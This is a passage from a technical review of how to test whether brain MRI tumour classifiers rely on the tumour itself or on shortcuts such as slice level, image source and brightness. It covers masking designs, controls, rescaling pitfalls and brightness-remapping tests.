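Across all heads and networks, the drop was between 0.0 and 3.6 points. The classifiers also still labelled nearly all of these images as containing a tumour after it had been removed. Depending on the head, they labelled 0.2 to 2.1% of the images "no tumour" before the removal and 0.2 to 2.2% after it.

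This is striking because "no tumour" had become a reasonable answer for every one of these images. The likely reason is that nearly all the tumour-free images came from Br35H, which tied an image's source to its class. Duong and colleagues conclude that the classifier distinguished tumour from no tumour mainly by cues outside the lesion.

The grey patch still shows the tumour's location, size and shape, so they measured how well the mask alone predicts the tumour's type. The 61.4% accuracy came from a logistic regression on the masks, each shrunk to a 16 × 16 grid.

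Given that baseline, an experimenter can't describe the covered images as free of information about the tumour. A mask can reveal more than the 61.4% indicates, because a linear model on a coarse grid misses fine detail. The classifiers may not have used the patch, though, because they had trained only on intact images.

The baseline also mixes location with size and shape. Two extra versions would separate them. A disc of fixed size, centred where the tumour was, keeps only the location. The original mask, moved to the centre of the image, keeps only the size and shape. If the disc does about as well as the full mask, location explains most of the result.

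The small drops may not generalise to every classifier. The frozen networks summarise an image by averaging features across all of it, which limits the effect of a change in one small area. Fully fine-tuned networks, which reached about 94% on the same collection, may depend on the tumour more. Duong and colleagues also report no control hole, but with drops this small, a control could hardly make the tumour look important.

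Another of their experiments suggests that the classifiers relied partly on features specific to Figshare. Within that collection, heads trained to separate the three tumour types scored 80.8 to 87.5%. Heads trained on all Figshare tumours and tested on SARTAJ tumours scored 36.1 to 38.8%, barely better than guessing. SARTAJ's doubtful glioma labels must explain some of the drop, and its mixture of sequences and viewing planes probably explains more.

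The heads still classified most of SARTAJ's pituitary tumours correctly, but few of its gliomas and meningiomas. Their balanced accuracy was 46 to 54%, so they were not simply labelling everything a pituitary tumour, which would have scored 33%. Pituitary tumours occur in the same place in every hospital's patients, so a cue based on location would be the most likely to keep working on scans from a different source.

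### Slices that somebody chose

Wallis and Buvat (2022), in *Clever Hans effect found in a widely used brain tumour MRI dataset*, classified tumours with high accuracy using no information about the tumours themselves. They propose that radiologists introduced the bias by selecting the two-dimensional slices, which put some of their own knowledge into the dataset.

This could happen because of how the Figshare slices were chosen. In *Retrieval of Brain Tumors with Region-Specific Bag-of-Visual-Words Representations*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2012) explain that the radiologists first read each patient's pathology report to learn the type of tumour, then picked the 1 to 14 slices that best represented the pathology. In their 2014 paper, Huang and colleagues describe a more mechanical rule, which was to take the slice on which the tumour looks largest and 1 to 10 of its neighbours.

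The two accounts don't quite match. Neither limit can apply to a whole patient, because the 89 glioma patients contributed 1,426 slices, an average of 16 each. The limits probably apply to each viewing plane separately. Under either rule, the chosen slices pass through the tumour, so their position in the head depends on where the tumour is.

Pituitary tumours are the clearest case of a tumour type that can be guessed from the rest of the slice. The gland hangs below the centre of the brain, so a horizontal slice through it is always low in the head, at about eye height, and a side-view slice is always close to the midline. Gliomas mostly grow in white matter, which extends much higher and farther from the midline. If someone paints over the tumour in a low horizontal slice, the skull base and the lower parts of the brain are still visible, so "pituitary tumour" remains a good guess.

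The level of a slice is distinct from its viewing plane, which is nearly useless as a cue in this collection. Huang and colleagues gave the following counts in 2014.

| Tumour | Patients | Horizontal | Side view | Front view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meningioma | 82 | 209 | 231 | 268 |
| Glioma | 89 | 494 | 495 | 437 |
| Pituitary tumour | 62 | 291 | 320 | 319 |

Glioma is the most common tumour type in all three planes. The best guess from the plane alone is therefore always "glioma", which is right for 46.5% of the slices.

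It is difficult to test whether a network depends on slice level with Figshare, because the dataset contains only the slices that radiologists chose. A partial test is to cover the tumour in meningioma slices. A network that depends on slice level should classify many of the meningiomas low in the head as pituitary tumours, but rarely those near the top. An experimenter can also estimate each slice's height, by hand or by matching it to a reference brain, and train a small classifier on only the plane and height. Its accuracy shows how well the choice of slice alone predicts the tumour type.

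An experimenter who has whole volumes can remove the cue by training and testing on slices from the same set of levels in every patient, whatever the tumour type. Some of those slices will contain no tumour and need to be labelled accordingly. The level is then much less predictive of tumour type, and a network can no longer use the radiologist's choice of slice.

### When location is fair evidence

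Radiologists routinely use location in diagnosis. A mass in the pituitary gland is far more likely to be a pituitary tumour than a glioma, whatever its texture. Some researchers deliberately give their networks location information. *Improving Deep Learning Models for Pediatric Low-Grade Glioma Tumors Molecular Subtype Identification* (2022) argues that conventional convolutional networks lose information about where a tumour is. Its method strengthens the location signal in the input, which significantly improved prediction of molecular subtypes in children's gliomas.

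A network that receives a whole volume has to find the tumour before it can use the tumour's position, and finding it is part of the diagnosis. If the network instead receives one hand-picked slice, the choice of slice already gives it part of the position. Its accuracy then depends on someone having already found the tumour and, in Figshare's case, having read the pathology report as well.

Radiologists would also choose the slice in a real hospital, so the cue could still help software that only suggests a type for a tumour a radiologist has already found. But the radiologist would choose without knowing the pathology, and might choose differently. The cue would not help software detect tumours, because healthy people have slices at every level too.

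Unusual cases help to tell these uses apart. Suppose a meningioma lies against the side of the skull, level with the pituitary gland but far from it. A network that locates the tumour should predict "meningioma" as long as the tumour is visible. If its prediction changes to "pituitary tumour" only when the tumour is covered, it uses slice level as a fallback. If it predicts "pituitary tumour" both times, slice level is overriding the visible tumour, and the network is likely to fail on patients whose tumours are in unexpected places. Such cases are rare, so a test set may have too few for a reliable percentage, but even a handful are worth examining one by one.

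### Explaining accuracy without the tumour

Several causes can keep accuracy high after the tumour is removed from the scan, and more than one may apply to the same network. Each would produce a different result in some further test.

| Possible explanation | Further test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| A rim of tumour survived | Widen the mask by a few pixels | Accuracy falls more than it does around a control hole |
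| The network uses swelling or displaced tissue | Remove the swelling too; compare patients with and without a midline shift | Accuracy falls without the swelling, or is higher in patients with a shift |
| The hole gives away the type | Cover the tumour with a rectangle or disc; add decoy holes | Answers change with the shape of the hole |
| The network uses slice level | Compare tumour types at the same level | The network confuses types that share a level |
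| The network recognises the patient | Retrain with a patient-disjoint split | Accuracy without the tumour falls |
| The network recognises the image source | Test within one source, then on another | Accuracy without the tumour falls on the new source |
| The network has a default answer | Count its answers for each true type | Most slices get the same label, whatever their type |

Counting how often a classifier gives each answer is a sensible first step because it takes no extra computing. A network that called every Figshare slice a glioma would have an accuracy of 46.5% but a balanced accuracy of 33.3%, so a default answer can't explain the 0.80 or more that Li and Oluwadare measured. In Duong and colleagues' experiment, the classifiers may have kept answering "tumour" as a kind of default, because training images that looked like Figshare images almost always contained a tumour.

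Changing the hole's shape or widening the mask doesn't require retraining the network. Ruling out patient recognition does, so it takes more computation, but the other results are hard to interpret without it.

Changing the source of the scans is the most ambiguous of these tests, because the scanners, patients and labels all differ at once. If accuracy falls as much on whole slices as on tumour-removed slices, the new scans may be harder to classify. If it falls only on tumour-removed slices, the area around the tumour probably contained a cue specific to the old source.

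Working within one collection does not fully remove the problem either. Asare cautions that the source of the images may explain part of the apparent separation between tumour types in the Kaggle collection, and Figshare may have a smaller version of the same problem. Some of its patient identifiers begin with "MR", and Li and Oluwadare found that all of these belong to glioma patients. The prefix may reflect only a difference in record-keeping, but it could also mean that one hospital or scanner supplied only gliomas, in which case the look of its images would reveal the label. To check, one could cover the tumours and compare how often the network still labels scans as glioma for glioma patients with and without the prefix. If it does much better on those with the prefix, it is probably using some feature of how their scans were made.

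## Removing the brightest pixels

On a contrast-enhanced scan, the tumour is often among the brightest parts of the brain, so an experimenter can remove much of it without a tumour mask by deleting every pixel above a brightness cut-off. This is convenient for collections with few masks, such as Kaggle's. But the cut-off also deletes healthy vessels and fat, so a drop in accuracy does not show that the classifier was using the tumour.

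### Running the test

The experimenter chooses a reference region R, which can be the whole image, the head or the brain, and a fraction q of its pixels to remove. The cut-off t is the brightness that only this fraction of the pixels in R exceeds. To remove the brightest 2%, for example, t is the 98th percentile. The mask is then

m = 1 where a pixel lies in R and x > t, and 0 elsewhere

The experimenter fills the masked pixels, runs the classifier again and repeats this for several values of q. Plotting the classifier's score against q gives a removal curve.

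If R is the whole image, the share of the head removed depends on how tightly the image is cropped. When the head covers 56% of the image, the median in Duong and colleagues' data, the brightest 2% of the image is about 3.6% of the head. It would be 5% if the head covered 40% of the image, and 2.5% if it covered 80%. If cropping varies by image source, and sources differ in their mix of classes, the test would remove more tissue from some classes than from others. Computing the percentile over the head avoids this, although much of what is removed may then be scalp fat. Computing it over the brain leaves the scalp intact but requires a true brain mask.

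Most published removal curves rank pixels by a heatmap, but ranking them by brightness works equally well. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI, records a classifier's confidence after each 5% of the image is removed, then reports the area under the whole curve and under its first 30%. Steps of 5% are too coarse for the start of a brain tumour curve, because 5% of a slice is about three times the area of an average tumour. Measuring confidence at 0.5, 1, 2, 3, 5 and 10% removed would show more detail there.

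*Evaluation of importance estimators in deep learning classifiers for Computed Tomography* (2022) uses two curves, one removing the most important pixels first and the other the least important, and measures the area between them. The equivalent for brightness is

A = (1/Q) ∫₀^Q [s_control(q) − s_bright(q)] dq

where Q is the largest fraction removed, s_bright is the score after removing the brightest pixels and s_control is the score after removing the same number of control pixels. A is the average extra drop caused by removing bright pixels rather than control pixels.

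The median brightness of the rest of the head is a reasonable fill for the removed pixels. The breast MRI study also tested values far outside the normal range, 10 standard deviations below or above the mean. The high value would make bright tissue brighter, and the low one would turn every vessel into a black dot. In the CT study on detecting contrast agent, the fill was 0 for scans with the agent and 1 for scans without it. Choosing the fill by the correct answer may add evidence for the wrong answer as well as remove evidence for the right one, so a tumour test should use the same rule for every class.

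Some preprocessing makes the brightest pixels impossible to rank. Duong and colleagues rescaled each head between its 1st and 99th percentiles, which gives the brightest 1% of its pixels the same value. Trying to select the brightest 0.5% by threshold then selects either no pixels or twice as many as intended. *Interpretable and Frugal Learning Systems Employing Multiresolution Pyramids and Volterra Kernels* (2026) describes a pipeline that typically clips volumes at the 0.5th and 99.5th percentiles before skull-stripping, so scalp fat and the brightest part of a tumour may end up equally bright. Experimenters can avoid this problem by ranking pixels by their original values and applying the resulting mask to the image the classifier receives. They should also report how many pixels the mask removed.

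The scanner also makes brightness vary gradually across an MRI scan, so the same tissue can be above the cut-off on one side of the head and below it on the other. Standard programs correct for this. If the classifier was trained on uncorrected scans, the experimenter can use a corrected copy to choose which pixels to remove, then remove them from the uncorrected image.

### Which tissue disappears

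| Sequence | Tissue removed early | Tumour tissue likely to remain |
|---|---|---|
| T1 with contrast | Enhancing tumour, vessels, dura, choroid plexus, normal pituitary gland, scalp fat | Dead core, swelling, parts that do not take up the agent |
| T1 without contrast | Scalp and marrow fat, then white matter | Most of the tumour |
| T2 | Fluid in and around the brain, cysts, swelling | Solid parts darker than fluid |
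| FLAIR | Swelling, other inflamed tissue | Fluid-filled parts |

On contrast-enhanced T1 scans, removing the brightest pixels may take out nearly all of a meningioma that brightens evenly, but only the rim of a glioblastoma whose centre is dead tissue. A larger drop in the classifier's performance on meningiomas could therefore occur simply because the test removed more of each tumour.

In some datasets, brightness is part of the definition of the tumour mask. *The University of Pennsylvania glioblastoma (UPenn-GBM) cohort* defines enhancing tumour as tissue that is brighter on contrast-enhanced T1 than on plain T1, and the dead core as tissue that is darker, so removing the enhancing tumour is partly the same operation as removing bright pixels.

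Non-enhancing tumour is harder to separate by brightness. *Brain Tumor Segmentation with Special Emphasis on the Non-Enhancing Brain Tumor Compartment* (2026) compares its average brightness with other parts of the tumour in BraTS scans. On contrast-enhanced T1 and FLAIR, its average differed significantly from those of the enhancing tumour, the dead core and the swelling. On plain T1 it was very similar to enhancing tumour, and on T2 the paper lists no significant difference from swelling. Even where the averages differ, individual pixels from different tissues can be equally bright, so a brightness cut-off will not follow the boundaries between tissues.

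### How much of the removal is tumour

As an illustration, a 512 × 512 slice has 262,144 pixels. The expert masks that Asare used cover 1.6% of the image on average, which would be 4,194 pixels here. The brightest 2% of the slice is 5,243 pixels. If 60% of the tumour is among them, 2,517 of the removed pixels, or 48%, are tumour. The other 2,726 come from elsewhere in the head, and 1,677 tumour pixels remain.

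Suppose the probability of the correct tumour type then drops from 0.95 to 0.60. The experimenter can't attribute the drop to the tumour alone or to brightness alone. The network may have relied on tumour tissue that was removed, or it may have responded to bright pixels regardless of what they showed. The missing vessels and dura, or the holes left in the image, could also have contributed.

Two overlap figures help to interpret the curve. With S as the set of removed pixels and T as the tumour mask, they are

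share of the tumour removed = |S ∩ T| / |T|

tumour's share of the removal = |S ∩ T| / |S|

In the example these are 60% and 48%. They require tumour masks, but a sample of slices with masks is enough for an estimate. The tumour's share has an upper limit that falls quickly as the experimenter removes more:

| Fraction of the slice removed | Pixels removed | Largest possible tumour share |
|---|---|---|
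| 0.5% | 1,311 | 100% |
| 1% | 2,621 | 100% |
| 2% | 5,243 | 80% |
| 5% | 13,107 | 32% |
| 10% | 26,214 | 16% |

The start of the curve is therefore the most relevant part for a tumour of average size. Testing small tumours requires removing even smaller fractions of the pixels, because a tumour covering 0.4% of the slice can make up at most 20% of the brightest 2%.

### Rescaling after the removal

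Many programs scale each image by its own darkest and brightest pixels. *Advances in the Use of Deep Learning*, a review of MRI in neuro-oncology, lists this min-max scaling as one of two common methods. If the program scales the image after the removal, it changes every pixel that the experimenter meant to leave alone.

Suppose pixel values in a slice run from 0 to 255 and are scaled by dividing them by the slice's maximum. If removing the brightest pixels lowers that maximum to 180, tissue with a value of 90 goes from 90/255, or 0.35, to 90/180, or 0.50. All the remaining tissue becomes 1.42 times as bright. Tissue at 180 now has a scaled value of 1.0, the same as the brightest pixels had before removal, so the slice still contains very bright pixels.

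Other kinds of scaling have the same fault. If the program scales by the 1st and 99th percentiles of the whole image, replacing the brightest 2% of pixels with a mid-grey makes the old 97th percentile the new 99th. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation also gives different results after the replacement. Suppose 95% of the pixels in a head have a mean of 90 and a standard deviation of 25, and the other 5% have a mean of 220 and a standard deviation of 15. Tissue at 120 is then 0.63 standard deviations above the overall mean, but 1.23 above it after the bright 5% are replaced with 90.

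An artefact control will probably not reveal the problem. Removing random pixels usually leaves at least one of the brightest in place, so the maximum and the control image's scale barely change. Subtracting the control's effect therefore does not remove the effect of rescaling from the result.

As with skull removal, the remedy is to calculate the scale from the intact slice and use it for every version. A simple check is that every unmasked pixel has the same value before and after the removal:

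(1 − m) · (x′ − x) = 0

This check belongs at the last step before the network, because the function that loads the images may rescale them automatically. An experimenter who saves ablated slices as image files and reloads them can easily miss the rescaling.

Resizing also changes pixels near a hole, so the check will fail there if resizing comes after the removal. The pipeline in *Do Synthetic Brain MRIs Reliably Improve Tumour Classification?* (2026) sets the background to zero before resizing, then applies the mask again and sets very dark pixels to zero to remove the fringe that resizing leaves. In a bright-pixel test, the edges of the holes are likewise worth inspecting for new bright fringes.

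### Controls for a bright-pixel test

Each control uses the same fill and the same fixed scale. The counts continue the illustrative example.

| Pixels removed | Number | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|---|
| Brightest in the slice | 5,243 | The main removal |
| Random pixels in the head | 5,243 | The effect of making many holes |
| Darkest pixels in the head | 5,243 | Whether losing any extreme value has a similar effect |
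| Bright pixels outside the tumour | 2,726 | Dependence on bright tissue that is not tumour |
| Bright pixels inside the tumour | 2,517 | Dependence on the bright part of the tumour |
| The rest of the tumour | 1,677 | Dependence on the dimmer part of the tumour |

A control that removes the darkest pixels must take them from inside the head, or it will remove only air. Random pixels are a weak control because they are scattered, as in Song and colleagues' bird experiment, while bright pixels form clumps and lines. A mirrored or shifted copy of the whole bright-pixel pattern is a better match, provided it stays inside the head and away from the tumour.

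Removing equal numbers of pixels does not change the image by equal amounts. Suppose the fill is 0.35. Replacing a bright pixel at 0.90 changes it by 0.55, while replacing a dark one at 0.05 changes it by 0.30. If random head pixels are typically 0.10 from the fill, removing the brightest pixels alters the image 5.5 times as much as removing random ones. It could therefore have a larger effect even on a network that has learned nothing about tumours. The total change is easy to report:

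D = Σ |x − x′|

The experimenter can run two controls that remove random pixels, one matching the number of pixels removed and the other matching D. In the example, matching D would take about 28,800 random pixels, roughly a fifth of the head, which covers 56% of the slice. If removing the brightest pixels has a larger effect than both controls, the difference is unlikely to come from the size of the change alone.

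Removing bright pixels also lowers the average brightness of the slice, and in the Kaggle collection that average may help to predict the label. When Vangala and colleagues added summaries of overall brightness to their classifier based on file properties, balanced accuracy for tumour against no tumour rose from 0.959 to 0.966. This small rise does not show how well brightness would predict the label alone, because the file properties already predicted most labels correctly.

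The most informative comparison is between removing bright pixels inside the tumour and removing them outside it. If removing 2,500 bright pixels from vessels and dura lowers the probability of "glioma" about as much as removing 2,500 from the tumour, the network probably responds to bright tissue whether or not it is tumour. If only the removal inside the tumour lowers the probability, the network depends on that part of the tumour, but it could still be using only its brightness. To test this, the experimenter has to change the brightness without removing the tissue.

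Bright pixels outside the mask can also be abnormal tissue. Meningiomas often have a "dural tail", an extension along the brain's membranes that makes their edges hard to draw, and the bright area around a glioma on FLAIR is mostly swelling. Leaving a margin of several pixels around the tumour reduces this problem. Reporting scalp fat separately from bright tissue inside the skull also helps, because fat is less likely to indicate the tumour's type.

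A network may also respond most strongly to a middle range of brightness. *How Do ConvNets Understand Image Intensity?* (2023) reports an experiment on artificial images in which the correct answer depended on brightness but did not simply rise with it. A large network was 98.2% accurate, and 97.6% accurate on a version with the pixels shuffled to remove shape. A smaller network fell from 91.7% to 84.5%. Convolutional networks can therefore learn to respond most strongly to a particular range of brightness. The experimenter can test for this by removing one band of brightness at a time, such as the 96th to 98th percentiles and then the 94th to 96th, while leaving the brighter pixels in place. Each band contains about the same number of pixels.

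### Networks that respond to bright anatomy

In *Tumor Delineation For Brain Radiosurgery by a ConvNet and Non-Uniform Patch Generation*, Krivov, Kostjuchenko and colleagues (2018) trained a network called DeepMedic to outline tumours for radiosurgery, a treatment that aims a high dose of radiation at a small target. They used contrast-enhanced T1 scans from a Moscow clinic. Many of the network's false detections were in bright structures and parts of the skull.

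They changed which healthy tissue the network saw during training, without removing anything from the scans. 30% of the healthy examples were centred on voxels above the 90th percentile of brightness. They also tried choosing tumour examples so that small tumours appeared as often as large ones. The table gives the number of false detections, apparently the average per scan. The 2005–2011 results come from cross-validation, and the 2017 results from networks trained on the older scans.

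| Tumour and scan dates | Standard training | More bright healthy tissue | More small tumours | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metastasis, 2005–2011 | 8.3 | 7.5 | 6.6 | 11.8 |
| Meningioma, 2005–2011 | 6.9 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 4.6 |
| Schwannoma, 2005–2011 | 1.6 | 1.7 | not tested | not tested |
| Metastasis, 2017 | 7.4 | 5.0 | 5.2 | 4.7 |
| Meningioma, 2017 | 4.3 | 2.5 | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| Schwannoma, 2017 | 1.8 | 1.4 | not tested | not tested |

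Training on more bright healthy tissue reduced false detections in five of the six comparisons, and the share of tumours found changed by less than one percentage point. This fits the idea that the original network confused bright anatomy with tumour. However, training on more small tumours also reduced false detections, even though it didn't target bright tissue. For metastases in the older scans, it worked better than training on more bright tissue, and combining the two methods gave worse results. The evidence for a brightness problem is strongest for meningiomas. In the 2017 scans, the network trained on more bright healthy tissue was also much more accurate at outlining meningiomas attached to the skull, but that group included only 10 meningioma patients.

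*Large-Scale Pre-training Enables Multimodal AI Differentiation of Radiation Necrosis* (Gomaa, Schwarz and colleagues, 2025) describes a later example, a classifier trained to distinguish regrowing tumour from radiation necrosis, which is tissue damage caused by radiation treatment. Both can appear as a growing bright area on contrast-enhanced T1. The input was a 64-millimetre cube centred on the lesion, with or without a mask marking it.

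With the mask, the network reached an AUC of 0.916 on patients from the same source as its training data and 0.764 on patients from a second hospital. Without it, the AUCs were 0.895 and 0.717. Maps of the network's attention suggest that the mask helped with small lesions near bright, healthy structures. Both versions concentrated on large lesions, but in two examples with small lesions next to the dura and the venous sinuses (large veins within it), the version without the mask concentrated on those structures instead.

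These scans had already been skull-stripped, so skull-stripping does not necessarily remove the bright tissue around the brain. Two examples cannot show how often the network makes this mistake, and an attention map does not measure what the network's output depends on. The lower AUC is also weak evidence, since the test sets were small (about 22 and 28 lesions). The network had also initially trained on images with masks, so removing the masks later may have reduced its accuracy for other reasons. A more direct test would be to fill the bright dura and sinuses in these scans and check whether the output changes more than it does after filling a matched region elsewhere.

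### A design for removing skull, tumour and bright pixels

No brain MRI study appears to have removed the skull, the tumour and the brightest pixels from the same classifier's inputs. Asare removed the background or the brain, and Duong and colleagues covered the tumour. Tinauer and colleagues combined skull-stripping with brightness thresholds, but they binarised the scans and retrained the networks.

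A three-way comparison could use a fixed classifier, one fill and one brightness scale, with a separate control for each removal:

| Removal | Control |
|---|---|
| Skull, scalp and face | A ring of equal area in the air around the head |
| Tumour mask | The same shape in healthy tissue |
| Brightest pixels in the brain, equal in number to the tumour mask | The same pattern, mirrored or shifted |

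Choosing bright pixels only from inside the brain keeps this removal from overlapping with the scalp removal. Choosing as many as the tumour contains makes the second and third removals the same size in every slice and makes the two overlap figures equal. For example, a tumour of 4,194 pixels would be compared with the 4,194 brightest pixels in the brain.

The overlap between those two sets will vary from slice to slice, and slices with low overlap better show which set the network depends on. At 20% overlap, the two removals delete mostly different tissue, so a network that depends on the tumour should be affected more by losing the tumour, and one that responds to bright tissue more by losing the bright pixels. At 80%, both removals delete nearly the same tissue, so similar drops reveal little. Low-overlap slices show dimmer tumours, which may be of particular types or grades, so the comparison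 should stay within one tumour type. Even then, a network might rely on brightness for bright tumours and on texture for dim ones.

Removing the skull and scalp is another check, because scalp fat is bright on T1 but is not tumour. If the network's predictions barely change without the scalp but change a lot without the brightest brain pixels, the network does not respond equally to all bright tissue. It could still respond to any compact bright spot inside the brain.

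The main obstacle is finding suitable scans. BraTS has tumour masks but no skulls. Figshare has both, but its single slices are hard to skull-strip. Radiosurgery archives would be a better source, because treatment planning requires outlining every tumour and the scans are whole volumes with the skull still present. Krivov and colleagues' older collection had 404 patients with metastases, 341 with meningiomas and 252 with acoustic schwannomas, enough for a three-class classifier. Results for the schwannomas would need to be reported separately, because these tumours grow from the same nerve in every patient and their location could predict the label as easily as it does for pituitary tumours.

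## Telling a response to brightness from recognition of a tumour

Suppose a classifier's answers barely change when someone removes the skull, but change a lot when they remove the tumour or the brightest pixels in the brain. It is tempting to conclude that the classifier understands what a tumour is. The reasoning usually goes like this:

1. Removing the skull and background changes little, so the classifier uses the brain.
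2. Removing the tumour changes a lot, so the classifier uses the tumour.
3. Removing the brightest pixels also changes a lot, and many of those pixels are tumour.
4. Therefore the classifier recognises tumours.

The error is in the last step, which infers what the classifier's evidence is from where the classifier gets it. Painting over a tumour removes its brightness, texture, border and shape all at once. The bright-pixel result doesn't help to separate these properties, because we would expect it both from a classifier that recognises tumours and from one that responds to anything bright.

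Published results often support only part of the argument. Asare concluded from his masking test that the fine-tuned networks relied mainly on the brain region, which is only the first step. The second step can also fail. When Duong and colleagues covered the tumours in the Kaggle collection, accuracy fell by at most 3.6 points, so there was hardly any dependence on the tumour to explain.

### A brightness threshold passes the same tests

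A rule with no knowledge of tumours can produce the whole pattern. Slide a square window 30 pixels wide (about 15 millimetres) across the slice, calculate the mean brightness at each position and keep the highest value:

b(x) = max over all positions of the mean brightness in the window

If b(x) is above 0.6, the answer is "tumour". Otherwise it is "no tumour".

In a made-up slice, healthy tissue has a brightness of 0.35 and the tumour, which is larger than the window, has a brightness of 0.80. Scalp fat is brighter, at 0.90, but it forms a band only 10 pixels thick between air and bone, which both have a brightness of about 0.05. A window centred on the scalp therefore averages (10 × 0.90 + 20 × 0.05) / 30, or 0.33.

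| Version of the slice | Highest window mean | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.80 | Tumour |
| Skull, scalp and face removed | 0.80 | Tumour |
| Tumour-shaped hole in healthy tissue, filled at 0.35 | 0.80 | Tumour |
| Tumour filled at 0.35 | 0.35 | No tumour |
| Brightest pixels in the brain filled at 0.35 | 0.35 | No tumour |

The rule ignores the skull, depends on the tumour and passes the artefact control. However, it would also classify any compact bright patch of that size as a tumour, and it would miss every tumour that is no brighter than its surroundings. A convolutional network can represent this rule with one filter followed by a maximum, so ordinary training could easily produce it.

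### What "understanding" would mean in a test

Papers rarely define "semantic understanding" of a tumour, but the phrase can be given a meaning that an experiment could contradict. It has two parts:

- The answer follows the lesion when the lesion's brightness changes.
- The answer does not follow brightness when there is no lesion.

An experimenter can measure both parts from p, the classifier's probability of "tumour", on five images: the intact slice with the tumour (x), the same slice with the tumour removed (x_r), the same slice with the tumour dimmed to the brightness of nearby tissue (x_d), a healthy slice (h), and that healthy slice with a bright patch added (h_b).

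retained response = [p(x_d) − p(x_r)] / [p(x) − p(x_r)]

false response = [p(h_b) − p(h)] / [p(x) − p(x_r)]

Suppose p is 0.95 for the intact slice, 0.15 without the tumour and 0.75 with the tumour dimmed. The retained response is 0.60 / 0.80, or 0.75, so three-quarters of the tumour's effect remains without its brightness. If a bright patch raises p from 0.05 to 0.13 in a healthy slice, the false response is 0.08 / 0.80, or 0.10. The window rule would have a retained response of 0 and, for a large enough patch, a false response of 1.

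Swelling and displaced tissue remain both when the tumour is dimmed and when it is removed, so without subtracting p(x_r), a classifier that responded only to the displaced tissue would appear to recognise the dimmed tumour. Neither ratio is usable when removing the tumour has almost no effect, because the denominator is then close to zero.

A classifier could do well on both measures by detecting an unusual texture or a sharp border, which requires much less than a radiologist's knowledge of tumours. But a good result would rule out brightness alone as the explanation for the result of the removal test.

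### Changing brightness without removing tissue

| Test | If the classifier responds to brightness | If it recognises the lesion | Distribution shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour set to the brightness of nearby tissue | The answer changes about as much as when the tumour is removed | The answer mostly stays | Mild to moderate: familiar texture at an unfamiliar brightness, and perhaps a seam |
| Bright patch added to healthy tissue | The answer moves towards "tumour" | The answer stays | Moderate: the patch is unlike anything in training |
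| Contrast reversed | The answer follows whatever is now bright | The answer mostly stays | Severe: every tissue looks wrong |
| Contrast remapped, order of brightness kept | The answer changes if absolute brightness matters | The answer stays | Mild |
| Histograms matched across slices | Accuracy falls if overall brightness matters | Accuracy barely changes | Mild, but healthy tissue changes too |
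| Another sequence of the same patient | Accuracy falls where the tumour is no longer bright | Accuracy falls less | Moderate for plain T1, severe for T2 |

Because of distribution shift, a steady answer after a severe change is strong evidence, while a changed answer is weak evidence.

**Dimming the tumour.** The simplest version subtracts a constant inside the tumour mask:

x_d = x − α(μ_T − μ_N)

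Here μ_T is the mean brightness of the tumour, μ_N is the mean brightness of a ring of tissue around it, and α runs from 0 (no change) to 1 (equal means). Testing several values of α shows whether the classifier's output changes gradually or switches abruptly at some brightness.

A constant shift works poorly for a tumour with a bright rim and a dark core. If half the tumour is at 0.90 and half at 0.20, its mean is 0.55. Shifting that mean to 0.35 leaves the rim at 0.70, still twice as bright as the tissue next to it. Matching by rank avoids this by giving the brightest 1% of tumour pixels the values of the brightest 1% of the ring, and so on down to the darkest. This keeps the pattern of light and dark inside the tumour but narrows its range, so some texture is lost along with the brightness.

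The control applies the same procedure to a healthy region, matching it to its own surroundings. This adds a seam but changes little else. As with filling a hole, the edit should come before any resizing.

A smooth bright oval added near the skull may look like a meningioma even to a radiologist, so a classifier that answers "tumour" is not clearly wrong. It is safer to brighten real healthy tissue in place, multiplying its intensity values so that the border between grey and white matter stays visible. A radiologist can then confirm that the result doesn't look like a mass.

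The choice of healthy slice can also decide the outcome. On the Kaggle collection's tumour-free slices, a classifier that recognises Br35H as their source may answer "no tumour" whatever the patch looks like, and so pass the test without being able to tell a bright patch from a tumour. Using a Figshare slice with its tumour covered avoids this problem, but Duong and colleagues' classifiers still called nearly all such slices tumours, so adding a patch could do little to raise the predicted probability of a tumour. The patch test therefore requires patients and healthy people to be scanned in the same way.

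**Remapping the whole image.** Multiplying every pixel by 0.8 looks like an obvious brightness test, but many classifiers pass it automatically. If the program rescales each image between its darkest and brightest pixels, the factor cancels:

(0.8x − 0.8 min) / (0.8 max − 0.8 min) = (x − min) / (max − min)

*Medical Foundation Model Features as Perceptual Loss for Brain MRI Contrast Dose* (2026) compares how stable several image encoders (networks that turn an image into a list of features) are when brightness is scaled by 0.8 or 1.2, among other changes. Some of these encoders normalise their input in a way that largely cancels brightness shifts, so their stability under those shifts reflects the preprocessing rather than what the network has learned. Training can have a similar effect. Duong and colleagues randomly varied brightness and contrast by up to 15% while fine-tuning their networks,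 so a test within that range would not show the networks anything new.

Linear intensity normalisation does not cancel a gamma change, x′ = x^γ. With γ = 1.5, a tumour at 0.80 moves to 0.72 and healthy tissue at 0.35 moves to 0.21. The tumour is still brighter, so a classifier that responds to relative brightness would pass the test. Only a change that alters the order of brightness, such as reversal, can expose that dependence. Reversal should apply only inside the head, because otherwise the air around it turns white.

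Histogram matching gives every slice the same number of pixels at each brightness level, which prevents a classifier from using overall brightness to predict the label. But it keeps the pixels' brightness ranking, so a bright tumour remains among the brightest areas of the slice. The tumour also takes up bright values that would otherwise have gone to vessels and fat, so healthy tissue ends up darker in slices with large tumours. A classifier retrained on the matched slices could use that difference as a cue.

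For a classifier trained on contrast-enhanced T1 scans, the most natural test is to give it the plain T1 scan of the same patient. The anatomy is the same, and the main difference is that the tumour has not taken up contrast agent. BraTS supplies both scans already aligned, so the test needs no artificial editing, although healthy vessels and membranes also lose brightness.

Some networks take all four sequences at once. *Probing and Inducing Clinical Modality Grounding in Brain Tumor Segmentation* (2026) sets out a test for three such networks, which outline tumours instead of classifying them. The test replaces one sequence at a time with zeros and measures how much worse the outline of each part of the tumour becomes. Researchers can then check whether the sequence that matters most for each part is the one a clinician would expect, such as contrast-enhanced T1 for the enhancing part.

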